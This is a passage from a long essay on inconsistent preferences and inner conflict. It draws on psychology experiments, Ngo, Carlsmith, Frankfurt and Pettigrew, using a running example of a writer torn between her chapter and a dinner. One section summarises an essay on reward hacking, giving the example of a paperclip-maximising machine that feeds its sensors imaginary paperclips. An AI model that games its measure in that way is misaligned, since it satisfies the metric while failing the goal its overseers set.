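Making reasons agree has a drawback if some of them are about facts. In the libel case, 49 percent of the 47 students in the analysis supported the company and 51 percent the investor, yet 93 percent were at least moderately confident that they had reached the best verdict. If one verdict was better, about half the students were wrong, and most of those were fairly sure of themselves. Perhaps neither verdict was better, but then nobody had good grounds for confidence.

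The students' judgments also influenced each other where they shouldn't have. In an earlier experiment with the same case, Holyoak and Simon made one of the arguments more favourable to one side. More students then decided for that side, and ratings of the other arguments shifted in its favour too, even when those arguments had little or nothing to do with the changed one. For example, whether a message ruined a company has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper. A judge who lets her answer to one question affect her answer to the other counts the same evidence twice.

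People may not notice that this has happened. After reaching a verdict, the students in the earlier experiment had trouble remembering how they had previously rated the arguments, so they could easily believe the case had always looked one-sided to them.

The danger is smaller when only tastes change. If Hanna comes to like cubicles a little more while choosing a job, she may not be getting any fact wrong, and she may enjoy the job more until the feeling fades. But she could also persuade herself that she can finish the chapter in one morning, and so go to the dinner. That belief makes Friday evening easier but leaves her later self with too little time on Saturday.

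The 2008 experiment found no sign that the shifts reverse people's preferences. On average, students' choices agreed with their original ratings, and the shifts only exaggerated the advantage one option already had. The shifts may therefore do more harm when someone has to decide how much to pay or how sure to be than when she only has to pick the better of two options.

### When conflict makes people consider both sides

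A person's thinking can become more one-sided while she is settling a decision. Some psychologists have found that goal conflict makes thinking about other questions less one-sided. *When conflicts are good* (Kleiman and Hassin, 2013) reports five experiments on people who were unaware that their goals conflicted.

Researchers can create such a conflict with a task in which people decide whether strings of letters are words. According to *Flexibility mindsets* (2021), a review of this research, some participants see words connected with two competing goals of student life, such as "party" and "bar" for one goal and "grades" and "lecture" for the other. Others see only neutral words. The psychologists assume that the first group briefly has both goals in mind, although nobody has mentioned a conflict.

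In three of the experiments, Kleiman and Hassin examined how people test a belief. HuffPost gives the example of meeting someone you think is an extravert. You might ask whether she enjoys big parties, which could confirm your belief, but not whether she likes spending time alone, which could count against it. People with a goal conflict tested beliefs in a less one-sided way. In the other two experiments, they were less prone to anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just considered.

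Having two compatible goals in mind did not produce the effect, and neither did reading pairs of words with opposite meanings. Participants also didn't report feeling more conflicted. The same psychologists had argued in *Non-conscious goal conflicts* (2011) that a conflict outside awareness can still make decisions slower and more variable, and increase physical arousal. Slow decisions can have other causes, so it helps that they used several signs of conflict at once.

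*Positive consequences of conflict on decision making* (Savary et al., 2015) reports four experiments in which people who had first encountered words connected with conflicting goals were more likely to make an unrelated choice instead of putting it off. These people also examined the options more systematically, which Savary and colleagues think made it easier to weigh one feature against another.

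The experiments with CD players, which this seems to contradict, studied a different kind of conflict. A student who can't decide between a Sony and an Aiwa is conflicted about the choice she is making. In the later experiments, people had a conflict about parties and grades, then made a choice about something else. Savary and colleagues propose that a conflict people aren't aware of can prompt them to think carefully without the unpleasant stress of an open conflict. Hanna, who worries about her chapter throughout dinner, may have the stress without thinking any more carefully.

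### How far the benefits reach

*Flexibility mindsets* explains this by proposing that people carry a way of thinking from one task to the next. To resolve a conflict, a person has to consider alternatives, either to find a way to reach both goals or to work out which matters more. She may keep considering alternatives after she turns to something else. But while she is dealing with the conflict, she has less effort to give to other things, and the review acknowledges that goal conflicts often impair performance and decisions. Being torn about the dinner might make Hanna write worse on Friday and judge a friend's plans more carefully on Saturday.

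Experiments on people who have to cooperate and compete with each other provide some support. In one, students imagined surviving a plane crash. Some had to work with the other survivors to recover supplies, but knew there wouldn't be enough for everyone. Others only had to compete. All the students then played an unrelated game in which they could share accurate or distorted information. In this experiment and a similar one with a real bonus (122 students in total), those who had only competed distorted more information than those who had also needed to cooperate.

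Students who had simply cooperated were honest too, so the benefit was only relative to pure competition. In two more experiments, with 185 students in total, those who had imagined both cooperating and competing with the same survivors responded more flexibly in a colour-matching task. Those who cooperated with their own group and competed against another did not, apparently because they had no conflict about how to treat any one person.

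Conflicting thoughts can also loosen people's existing opinions. In two experiments with 141 and 146 students, some participants read that a group of people, such as asylum seekers, was "not deceptive", while others read that it was "reliable". To understand the first phrase, a reader has to think of deception and then reject it. Students' earlier trust in the group predicted their later trust much less strongly if they had read the phrases with "not". Their judgments became more flexible but not necessarily more accurate, since someone with good reasons for her first opinion could end up further from the truth.

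In 2013, Laura Rees and colleagues reported that people with mixed emotions made more accurate judgments. This is a stronger claim than saying they were more open-minded, because a person can consider both sides of a question and still weigh them badly.

These benefits should appear mainly when someone's first answer is likely to be wrong and she has time to consider another. If she already knows the right answer, looking for alternatives only slows her down. Motivation can matter too. According to the review, clashing thoughts, such as an image of a priest in front of a mosque, often make people more flexible only if they want to understand things thoroughly.

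The evidence also calls for caution, because many of these experiments depend on brief exposure to words or imagined scenes, and psychologists have had trouble repeating several well-known results from such methods. Much of the research described in the review is also its writers' own work.

Even if the benefits of inner conflict are real, a person wouldn't need incoherent preferences to get them. A student can firmly rank her grades above parties and still feel drawn to both when she sees the words.

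## How inner conflict is settled, and what settling it costs

A person can know what she prefers and still feel conflicted. At six on Friday, Hanna may be sure that the chapter matters more to her than the dinner and still want to go out. She could try to stop wanting the dinner. She could admit she wants it and accept missing it. Or she could look for an evening that gives her enough of both.

### Suppressing a want

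Hanna might tell herself that only a lazy person would go out with a chapter unfinished. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote a series of essays on motivation called *Replacing Fear*, regards this kind of self-criticism as coercion. He pictures the mind as a set of parts, each with its own beliefs and aims, and thinks the more articulate parts use harsh judgments to control the others. He doubts that this is reason overruling emotion, because the criticism is angry. When a child throws food on the floor every day, some parents get angry and others calmly try to do a little better tomorrow. People could treat their own lapses calmly too, but they seldom do.

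Coercion often works at first. In one of Ngo's examples, someone gets much more done by writing out a schedule, until he comes to dread writing it. Another person keeps thinking about work on holiday, and eventually stops pushing for holidays at all. The resentment can also spread to occasions without any conflict. Hanna might come to dislike her desk even on evenings when nobody has invited her anywhere, because she knows she would make herself sit there if they had. Ngo thinks it is sometimes fine for people to coerce themselves, but that they do it far more than they would to anyone else, because it is easy to get away with in the short term. He thinks they then often deal with the damage by coercing themselves more.

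Suppression can also miss the cause of the problem. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes protective parts that override a person's plan when it seems likely to lead to something that was once catastrophic. If Hanna avoids writing because a teacher once humiliated her over a story, calling herself lazy won't make her less afraid.

Ngo argues mainly from everyday examples and his experience with internal family systems therapy. There is also some experimental evidence that suppression backfires. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students not to think about a white bear. The students kept thinking about it, and when they were later free to do so, they thought about it more than students who had been told to think about it from the start. But the experiment tested thoughts, and a suppressed want may not return in the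 same way.

### Ranking the wants and accepting a loss

Hanna could instead admit that she would love to go and decide that the chapter comes first. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), explains how this differs from rejecting a desire. Someone who wants to go to a concert and to a film can put the concert first, and if he can't get a ticket, he will happily see the film. But if he wants to congratulate an acquaintance and notices that he also has a jealous wish to hurt him, he doesn't rank that wish second. He rejects it, so if he misses his chance to congratulate the man, he won't make a cruel remark instead.

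For Hanna, the dinner is like the film. If a power cut stops her writing, she can go out and enjoy herself. If she had persuaded herself that going out was shameful, she would have spoiled her second choice as well. Ranking the two options still leaves her with a loss, since she knows what she is missing and may think about it all evening.

Ranking options is harder when a person's preferences are circular. Carlsmith argues that she loses something by making them coherent, because they were her real preferences and she had something at stake in each of them. He rejects the claim, sometimes made by people who recommend coherence, that she loses nothing because she only stops working against herself. Hanna, for example, prefers writing alone to the drink, the drink to the dinner, and the dinner to writing alone. She can make her preferences coherent by reversing any one of the three.

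| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Dinner over writing alone | Writing alone, drink, dinner |
| Writing alone over the drink | Drink, dinner, writing alone |
| Drink over the dinner | Dinner, writing alone, drink |

Each change gives her a different favourite evening, and the threat of a money pump again gives her no reason to adopt one change over another. Choosing at random would be less arbitrary, but as Carlsmith points out, she would still lose one of her preferences, and each would have a one in three chance of being the one she loses.

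How much Hanna loses by giving up a preference depends on why she has it. Two of her preferences put work ahead of a little extra company. Considering them together, she may notice that the two small amounts of company add up to the difference between a full table and no company. She might then decide that one of these preferences was a mistake and not miss it. Carlsmith's objection applies when she has considered all three preferences together and still cares about each of them.

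### Bargaining between wants

Ngo's alternative to coercion is trust. In *Trust develops gradually via making bids and setting boundaries*, he describes trusting someone as letting them do as they wish because you believe they will take your interests into account. People build trust by making requests, and by refusing requests that they would resent having granted. A friend who says she is too tired to talk about your problems tonight makes it easier to ask her next time, because you know she means it when she agrees. A refusal can also start a negotiation, and once both people have said what they really want, they can often find a compromise that suits both.

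He applies this to the parts of one person. Suppose Hanna's friends meet at six and stay until midnight. When nothing distracts her, she writes a page an hour. If she is torn between writing and joining them, she sits at her desk until ten, checking her phone and writing half a page an hour. She then spends two hours half-listening to her friends, which is worth about one hour of proper company.

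| How she spends the evening | Pages | Hours of proper company |
|---|---|---|
| Torn, leaving at ten | 2 | 1 |
| Writing without distraction | 6 | 0 |
| Dinner without distraction | 0 | 6 |
| Writing until nine, then dinner | 3 | 3 |

If she arranges to write until nine and then join her friends, she gets more pages and more company than she did when she was torn between them. She gains both, so she doesn't need to decide whether a page is worth more than an hour with friends. The gain comes entirely from the attention she was wasting. Compared with an undisturbed evening of only writing or only seeing friends, the compromise gives her less of one and more of the other. Tossing a coin between those two evenings would also give her three pages and three hours on average, but every Friday she would get either no pages or no time with friends.

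Hanna may find it hard to leave at nine if the chapter is going well. If she stays for another hour, she will find it harder next Friday to believe that she will leave on time, and she may start checking her phone again. Ngo suggests that someone who has often ignored one of her own needs may have to prove that she will respect it, even if that means giving something up. For example, she might take a day off she has promised herself even though something urgent has come up at work. He expects that after a few such occasions she will be able to do more of what she refused, because most things are less frightening when you trust yourself to stop.

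This bargain is between two things Hanna wants at the same moment, whereas the earlier bargains were between Hanna on Monday and Hanna on Saturday. In one way it is more like a trade between people, because Hanna suffers for neglecting either want while she is neglecting it. Saturday's Hanna can't punish Friday's Hanna for leaving her no pages, but if Hanna ignores her wish for company, thoughts of her friends can slow her writing at once.

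The trade argument and the conflict argument overlap here, because trade between her wants frees her attention, which is the benefit claimed in the conflict argument. She gets that benefit at seven only if she trusts herself to leave at nine, so even an agreement between present wants depends on a slightly later self. A person with no later self could still gain if she carried out the whole compromise at once, for instance by taking a notebook to the restaurant and writing down ideas as they came.

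### What a want needs in order to bargain

The table assumes that more pages always satisfy one of Hanna's wants better, and that more company does the same for the other. Many wants aren't like this. As Carlsmith says, a preference for A over B is only a preference about what to do when choosing between A and B. It doesn't include a wish for as much as possible of whatever A has. If we give each preference its own small utility function, we can prove that a bargain would satisfy all of them better, but we have added a structure that the person may not have.

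Hanna's preference for the drink over the dinner is hard to settle by bargaining. If she overrules it this Friday, extra pages on Saturday can't make up for that, because the preference wasn't about pages. She also can't partly act on it. Bargaining may therefore work well for broad goals that she can partly meet, but badly for the circular preferences that started the argument.

Ngo offers a partial answer, which is to look for the concern behind a want. Someone torn between giving more to charity and spending more on holidays with friends may want the first because they fear seeming selfish, and the second because they fear not seeming cool. If those fears are the real issue, they can deal with them in more ways than by dividing the money. Similarly, Hanna might find that she prefers the drink because large groups tire her, and she could then sit at the quiet end of the table. But Ngo admits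 he isn't sure there is a clear line between listening to a part of oneself and inventing one. Hanna may have made up the concern about large groups, in which case changing seats would satisfy a want she never had.

Carlsmith thinks it is generally great to help one's parts stop wasting what they care about in needless conflict. But he worries that someone who relies too much on this picture of herself as a set of parts will stop making decisions. She would ask which arrangement her parts would accept, as if she were only the place where they meet, when she ought to decide for herself what to do.

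### Agreement without pretence

A compromise can also fail because a person is wrong about what she wants. Preference falsification means reporting preferences one doesn't have, usually under pressure from other people. An employee who thinks a plan is hopeless might praise it because his manager likes it. Hanna could similarly tell herself that she never cared about the dinner. Her wants would then appear to agree, but only because she had misreported one of them.

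Short-term and long-term wants conflict by default, but Hanna should be able to reach an honest agreement between them, weighing one against the other without denying either, as long as she stays clear about which one an action serves. She can honestly describe a sacrifice as "I'm missing a dinner I would enjoy because I want to finish the book," but not as "I don't like dinners." To check, she can ask herself whether she would go if the chapter were already finished.

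People can also connect their short-term and long-term wants without pretending. Someone who has just agreed to buy a house may be happy that evening, months before she moves in, because she expects to enjoy living there. If Hanna feels a similar pleasure when she finishes a page, she gets something from writing now as well as later, and doesn't have to talk herself out of any of her wants.

It isn't obvious why this should take less pretence inside one person than between several. Perhaps a person can hide less from herself than from others, or perhaps she judges all her wants by a single standard. But inner pretence is harder to discover. Colleagues can ask each other whether they really like the manager's plan, while nobody else can check whether Hanna likes dinners. People also change their opinion of what they can't have, like the fox who decided that the grapes were sour. In the experiments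 on choosing between jobs, students' ratings shifted towards the job they were choosing and mostly shifted back within a week. A little misreporting may therefore be a normal part of making up one's mind.

Pressure from other people can cause the inconsistency. If Hanna tells her editor on Monday that her book matters most to her, and tells her friends on Tuesday that they do, her preferences may seem to have changed even though she has only been agreeing with whoever is in the room. In that case she needs to find out what she thinks when nobody is listening, rather than strike a bargain between her wants.

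### Seeing more whole

In a second essay, *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith explains what he does value in working through inconsistent preferences. He wants people to understand what they could be and what they already are, and then to choose.

His main example comes from population ethics. It seems better to make everyone in a paradise happier and add an enormous number of lizards whose lives are just worth living. It then seems better to share the happiness equally, as long as the total rises too, which leaves every creature barely happy. But the original paradise seems far better than a world of barely happy lizards. These judgments form a circle, like Hanna's.

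Carlsmith used to feel pulled back and forth by this conflict. He now imagines the parts of himself that care about each judgment sitting at one table, looking at all the options, and admitting that they can't have everything they hoped for. He isn't yet trying to decide which judgment to give up, and the parts don't bargain with each other. He reports that the struggle gave way to a quiet sadness and that he felt freer. He also noticed doubts he had missed before, and the principle about sharing out happiness now appeals to him less.

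That is one man's report of his own mind, but it suggests that part of the distress of inner conflict comes from still hoping to avoid the loss. If so, Hanna might feel calmer once she accepts that no evening will satisfy all three of her preferences, even if she hasn't yet changed any of them.

Understanding what one already is takes more work. Carlsmith has friends who once wanted a simple moral theory and now say that their values are a mess. He sees the attraction of saying so, since it lets them stop suppressing things they care about. But he thinks they lose some self-knowledge. A person who judges each case by what feels right may not know what her choices add up to. Hanna might say that her friends and her book matter equally to her, then look through her diary and find that she stayed at her desk on forty of the last fifty Fridays.

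She still can't work out from the diary what to do next Friday. Carlsmith imagines someone who is horrified to hear of a dog kept for months in a cramped cage but feels nothing about a pig in the same conditions. He realizes that his sympathies follow the customs of the country he grew up in. He could conclude that he doesn't care about pigs. But if he thinks about what the pig is going through and therefore stops eating pork, Carlsmith would say that he does care about pigs, however little he feels. What people value depends partly on what they decide to do, so it isn't completely fixed before they decide. This has limits, since nobody can simply choose to love eating bricks.

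When Hanna settles a conflict by bargaining, she takes her wants as given and looks for the best arrangement between them. In Carlsmith's account, her decision also helps determine what she wants. If she starts leaving her desk at nine because her friends matter to her, she makes it true that they matter that much.

A commenter on the essay doubted that tidy values bring more self-knowledge. Carlsmith had written that a committed utilitarian at least knows he is a force for total utility. The commenter replied that this is less informative than it sounds, because nobody has explained exactly how to turn experiences into numbers that can be added up. Someone whose values are untidy sees herself more accurately if she admits it.

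The reader seems to be right that self-knowledge doesn't require a single scale, and Carlsmith himself warns against simplifying or "killing parts of yourself" to become easier to understand. He also accepts that examining one's values takes time away from other things. His account therefore gives Hanna good reason to look at her circular preferences together, but not always to straighten them out.

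### Wholeheartedness and its critics

Frankfurt asks for more than understanding. He thinks a person should be wholehearted, meaning that she fully stands behind some of her desires and is not divided about which ones. She can still have conflicting desires. The man who congratulates his acquaintance may still feel jealous, but he is wholehearted if he has no doubt that he sides with his goodwill. Hanna could be wholehearted about writing on Friday while her mouth waters at the thought of the restaurant.

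Wholeheartedness removes the need to keep reopening the question, though it doesn't guarantee peace. A divided person has no settled position from which to resist temptation, because whichever desire wins, she has acted against something she endorses.

Other philosophers, including D. Justin Coates in *A Wholehearted Defense of Ambivalence* (2017) and Simon Feldman and Allan Hazlett in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* (2021), think it can be right to remain divided, on the grounds that attitudes should fit the things they are about. If a job is both admirable and cruel, someone who feels only enthusiasm has overlooked the cruelty. The young man in Sartre's example has good reason to stay with his mother and good reason to fight, so if he left without feeling divided, we might wonder whether he had understood what he was leaving.

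Frankfurt could accept much of this. The young man can stand fully behind his decision to leave and still grieve for his mother, just as Hanna can miss the dinner she has decided against. Frankfurt and his critics disagree about someone who, after thinking as well as he can, still doesn't know which side he is on. Frankfurt sees a defect in that person's will, while his critics think the person may be responding correctly to a situation in which neither side is clearly right.

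The answer may depend on what the young man has to do next. If he doesn't have to leave until spring, he loses little by staying undecided through the winter, and he may learn something. Once the boat is about to sail, he will either go or stay. He can act without pretending the question is settled, though he may then feel torn for years. Defenders of ambivalence can accept this, because a feeling can be painful and still appropriate, as grief is.

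### Inconsistency as a protection

*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, an online essay from early 2026 in a series on conflict between sub-agents, suggests that inconsistent preferences may even be useful. This is a conjecture, which its author hopes to turn into a mathematical model or test. It starts from active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their observations match what they expect or prefer to observe. Such an agent has direct access only to its own internal states, not to the world, so it could cheat. For example, a machine built to maximise paperclips could connect its sensors to a simulator and observe an endless supply of imaginary ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of a goal instead of the goal.

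In the essay's human example, Alice wants to be successful but can only judge this by how successful she feels. She avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would hurt, and applies to a worse one that is sure to accept her. She also feels guilty, because a friend might think that only a loser wouldn't try. The guilt may make her apply after all, and give her a chance at success she would have missed by avoiding rejection. The essay proposes that Alice switches between the two goals, and that this protects her in case the one she favours is a bad guide.

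The example shows that a second motive is useful, but not that inconsistency is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has a 30 percent chance of admission, and that admission would raise her feeling of success by 6 while rejection would lower it by 5. Applying is then worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.7 to her, so she doesn't apply. If not applying also makes her feel guilt worth −3 to her, she applies, because −1.7 is better than −3. A single utility function can include both the pride and the guilt, so her preferences are coherent. If she instead acted on each motive half the time, she would apply only half the time.

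One reply in the essay's defense is that any single score can be gamed, including one that adds up pride and guilt. Alice could, for example, tell her friend that she had applied when she hadn't. If her goals kept changing, no one trick would satisfy her for long, unless the same trick satisfied all of them. But some tricks do. If Alice convinces herself and her friend that prestigious universities are overrated, she can feel successful by both measures and still not apply.

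One commenter on the essay found a simpler explanation more plausible. People often fool themselves, and when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing and want an accurate sense of how they are doing. The author agreed that people game their own rewards all the time, but said the puzzle is why they don't do it until it kills them. If the commenter is right, Alice's steady wish not to deceive herself protects her, and that wish is compatible with coherent preferences.

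## Where the two arguments give different advice

A person can be torn without being changeable, and vice versa. Suppose four people each have five free three-hour evenings and an empty spare room that they could turn into a study or a guest room for friends.

| | Wants the same thing every day | Wants something different each day |
|---|---|---|
| Untroubled | Ruth wants a study and gets on with it. | Ines happily builds a study on Monday, then happily clears it out on Tuesday to make a guest room, and so on. |
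| Torn | Tomas prefers the study every evening, but agonises over the guest room for an hour before he starts. | Karl changes his mind as often as Ines does, and also agonises for an hour each evening. |

The hours below are invented, and assume that it takes an hour to clear out the previous evening's work.

| Hours in the week | Ruth | Tomas | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agonising | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
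| Clearing out earlier work | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Work that is later cleared out | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Work still in place on Friday night | 15 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Tomas has the problem in the conflict argument but not the one in the trade argument, because each evening he can rely on himself to continue the next day. Ines has only the trade problem, Karl has both, and Ruth has neither.

Ines seems much worse off than Tomas only because an unfinished room is worth little. Suppose an hour's work is worth 1, partly for the pleasure of doing it and partly for the result. Ines enjoys all fifteen hours, including the clearing out, but keeps the results of only two. Tomas enjoys ten hours and keeps all the results. If half the value of the work lies in the result, her week is worth 8.5 and his is worth 10. If a quarter does, hers is worth 11.75 and his is still worth 10. They do equally well when the result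 accounts for about 38 percent of the value.

The benefits of peace and steadiness also depend on each other. Someone who stops agonising has more attention for work, and more of that work lasts if he doesn't later undo it. If Karl stopped agonising but kept changing his mind, his lasting work would rise from one hour to two. If Tomas stopped agonising, his would rise from ten hours to fifteen.

### When one remedy causes the other problem

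The two arguments can also recommend remedies that work against each other. Ines could have a desk built into the wall on Monday to stop herself changing the room back. On Tuesday she would want a guest room and be stuck with a desk. She might then work on the study anyway, but only after an hour of wishing she could remove the desk. Like Tomas, she would get more lasting work done but enjoy her evenings less.

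Tomas could stop agonising by following whichever wish feels stronger when he opens the door. But on some evenings he would want the guest room more, and he would become like Ines. He would do better to decide on the study once and accept that he'll have nowhere for friends to stay.

Ines could reply that she does have a steady aim: to make good use of the room. Bratman considers a similar reply for Sartre's young man, who keeps switching between his mother and the Free French but may intend throughout to give his loyalties their due. Bratman thinks the young man still governs himself less well over time, because he could have kept both the broad plan and the narrower one. The practical loss is easier to see in Ines's case, because intending to use the room well doesn't give anyone a place to sleep.

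### A last choice

Only the conflict argument applies to someone making her last choice, because she has no future self to trade with. But it can be hard to tell whether she is torn between conflicting preferences or her preferences have changed.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion but wants to call a priest on his deathbed. Economists often treat temptation as a temporary change in preferences, which would make Bill like Ines. Pettigrew thinks this leaves out the tension people feel when they are tempted. He suggests that Bill still cares more about integrity than comfort, but that terror is interfering with the usual connection between his values and his actions, which would make him more like Tomas.

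Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican. On the way home she is in a car accident, and as she is dying she calls a priest. In her case, Pettigrew thinks we should say that she has really changed and is acting on her own values.

If he is right, Brenda has no conflict to resolve and Bill does. But Bill can't work out what to do just by seeking relief from conflict, because he might feel calmer either with a priest beside him or after firmly deciding against one. Pettigrew's reason for not calling the priest is that it would go against what Bill values, and that reason would hold even if refusing left Bill frightened.

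### A plan she will forget

Suppose Hanna will wake up tomorrow with no memory of what she decided tonight. Bratman points out that an intention can control a later action only by persisting until the time comes to act, shaping what the person thinks and does along the way. Hanna's intention will not persist, so she can't rely on it.

She can still help her later self by leaving an outline on the desk or money in the bank. But she won't remember what she chose or turned down, so staying in tonight can't serve as a precedent for next Friday, and she can't follow Kay's rule of never taking anything worse than an option she has turned down.

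Steady preferences are therefore worth more to a forgetful person. If Hanna always prefers writing to the dinner, she will write on Saturday without needing to remember a plan. When she has no preference, a fixed habit, such as taking whichever option comes first alphabetically, would work almost as well.

Hanna's conflict tonight is much the same as anyone's, but harder to relieve. In the experiments on unfinished goals, making a specific plan stopped people's intrusive thoughts, but apparently only if they meant to carry it out. Hanna can't seriously mean to carry out a plan she expects to forget, so she would have to write it down and trust herself to follow the note.

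### Values that will change

People can also foresee that they will come to value different things. Pettigrew spent more than ten years deciding whether to adopt a child. He preferred time with friends to time spent parenting, but he had seen other people reverse that preference once they had children. It wasn't clear whether he should decide by the values he had or by those he would acquire.

Pettigrew proposes that a person evaluate each possible outcome by taking a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves would value it. She would then choose the option with the highest expected value, using her present beliefs about what is likely to happen. Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation with many members, in which the present self is the current chief executive.

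One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She doesn't value the conformity of police work very highly, but she knows that people who train for the police often come to value it more. He gives these illustrative numbers.

| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.3 |
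| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, Aneri should join the police. She should join whenever her future self has more than a quarter of the total weight, because the 18 then makes up for the two low values.

Pettigrew rejects equal weights, partly because they would too often require people to adapt their values to their surroundings. Someone living under an oppressive government might get a higher score by learning to approve of it than by opposing it. He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of the present self's memories, beliefs and values, and some weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefited the present self.

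This also affects Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension savings to charity. Fernando wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, because his future self's values are so different from his present values. If his future self cared even more about keeping the money, that self's values would differ even more and get less weight.

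This protects the donation only if the weight falls fast enough. Suppose Fernando's past and present selves value signing at 6 and not signing at 4, while his future self values them at 2 and 10. Signing is better if the future self has less than 20 percent of the weight. If the future self instead values not signing at 100, its weight has to be below 2 percent. Pettigrew expects the two effects to balance, but that also depends on how fast the weight falls.

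The method also requires a common scale for different selves. The 18 that Aneri's future self gives to police work and the 6 she now gives to conservation must be measured in the same units and from the same zero, so that the first is three times the second. Some philosophers doubt that we can compare selves this way, so Pettigrew has to defend the assumption separately.

### Why giving weight is different from trading

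In a trade, each side gives something up because it expects something in return. Pettigrew, by contrast, gives future selves weight whether or not they do anything for the present one. He imagines a group of people who take turns making decisions. Whoever is in charge ought to consider what the others want, even if they have done nothing for her, because they have no power to decide for themselves. In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes the claim of other selves as something like a moral duty.

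Pettigrew's treatment of the past is even less like a trade. Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music, often studying when she would rather have been with her friends. Then she lost interest in music and wanted to study physics. He thinks she owes her past selves some consideration if they worked to give her a free choice, without expecting anything back. But he thinks she owes them nothing if they worked so that she would become a musician, because that was an investment. Otherwise people could put others in their debt by doing them favours they hadn't asked for.

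If Hanna prepared the outline on Monday in order to get the chapter written, then by this standard she doesn't owe it to her Monday self to write on Saturday. The trade argument is about exactly this kind of exchange. The book may still give her a good reason to write.

Giving weight to other selves also doesn't make a person's choices steady. If Aneri always gives her present self the most weight, her preferences will change as she becomes a different kind of person. Pettigrew accepts that she could lose money this way. In his example, someone pays in the morning for a ticket to the musical *Hamilton* when he could have had one for *In the Heights* free, and pays again in the afternoon to switch. Pettigrew denies that this makes the person irrational. Someone who preferred *In the Heights* all day would have saved the money, but would do worse, judged by the morning's preference for *Hamilton*,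 if he had no chance to switch in the afternoon. On the trade argument, the wasted money still counts as a loss, whether or not the person was irrational.

The trade argument doesn't help Aneri choose a career either. In both careers she could expect to keep wanting the job she had, so her later selves would continue what she started. The conflict argument doesn't help if she would be equally untroubled in both. She is asking which values to use, and she could form a steady and peaceful set around either job.

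### The kind of coherence each argument supports

A person can rely on her later selves only if she chooses steadily, or at least predictably, from one occasion to the next. To be free of conflict now, she needs to settle which of her active goals she will act on and stop reconsidering. Neither requires her to put all her preferences on one numerical scale.

Hanna's circular preferences among the evenings can be steady. If she is offered two of the three options each Friday, she will always make the same choice from each pair, and her friends and later selves can plan around it. To show that the circle harms her, we also have to assume that someone will offer her a series of trades that leaves her worse off, and that she won't keep to a plan for avoiding it.

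Even someone without circular preferences may lack a utility function that covers gambles. Pettigrew discusses an example that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In it, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls, and you choose first between gambles A and B and then between C and D.

| Ball | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | £1m | £1m | £0 | £0 |
| 90 | £0 | £1m | £0 | £1m |
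| 91–100 | £5m | £1m | £5m | £1m |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is certain to make them rich, but prefer C to D, because both are risky and C has the larger prize. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. In each choice, the first 89 balls pay the same whichever gamble you take, so only the other eleven matter, and they offer the same alternatives both times. If u is the utility of a sum, A is better than B by 0.1u(£5m) + 0.01u(£0) − 0.11u(£1m), and C is better than D by the same amount.

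Someone could still choose B and C every day of her life without hesitating. Her later selves would agree with her, and she would have no inner conflict. To criticise her, we need a further premise, for example that a choice should never depend on results that are the same whichever option she picks. That premise may be true, but it doesn't follow from the value of trade or of peace of mind.

The conflict argument is even further from justifying a utility function. It gives Hanna a reason to settle the choice between writing and dinner tonight, but not to rank thousands of options she'll never think about. She doesn't have to settle the choice the same way every time, either. Frankfurt worried that a person who cares deeply about both her career and her family has no coherent standard to choose by when the two conflict. *Is Practical Deliberation Bound by a Coherency Requirement?* (2022)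 argues that deliberation doesn't require such a standard, and that a conflicted person can express both concerns over time by acting sometimes on one and sometimes on the other.

Hanna could alternate, writing on one Friday and seeing her friends on the next. If she follows a regular pattern, her later selves know what to expect, and an evening with friends doesn't undo any of her writing. Someone who saw only her choices might still think that she kept changing her mind, like Ines. However, the trade argument counts against alternating only when one action undoes another or when nobody can predict the next one.

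### How conflict and reversal may cause each other

The four people with spare rooms were invented to keep the two problems apart. In practice, each problem might lead to the other.

If Ines expected to clear the room out tomorrow, she might wonder whether to bother putting up shelves tonight. Some experiments partly support this. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) found that people who could still reverse a decision kept it more in mind, had less working memory to spare and felt more regret. *Reversible decisions* (2013) found that people thought more readily of the good points of what they had chosen when they couldn't reverse the choice. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, reports that people want to be able to change their decisions even though they end up less satisfied when they can.

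But the people in these experiments could change their minds, which is different from expecting to. Tomas, for example, could sell his desk at any time but knows he never will. So the claim that expecting a reversal unsettles people is still a hypothesis. Being able to reverse a decision also has advantages. In *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, people who could undo their moves in a road-building task planned less carefully at first but improved as they went along.

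Conflict might also make later reversals more likely. In the earlier example where Hanna decides by recalling memories, she slightly prefers the dinner but still chooses writing 27 percent of the time. If each Friday is independent of the last, her choice will differ from the previous week's about 39 percent of the time, although her preferences never change. With a strong preference, she would almost never switch. This follows from the assumptions of the example, and whether it happens to real people is a second hypothesis. Conflict could also make reversals less likely, since someone who has spent a miserable hour deciding may refuse to reopen the decision.

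If both hypotheses are true, people like Ines and Tomas should be rarer than people like Ruth and Karl. Tomas's agonising would sometimes end with him choosing the guest room. Ines could stay untroubled only while she didn't foresee what she would do the next day, and after a week of clearing out her own work, she would have good reason to foresee it.
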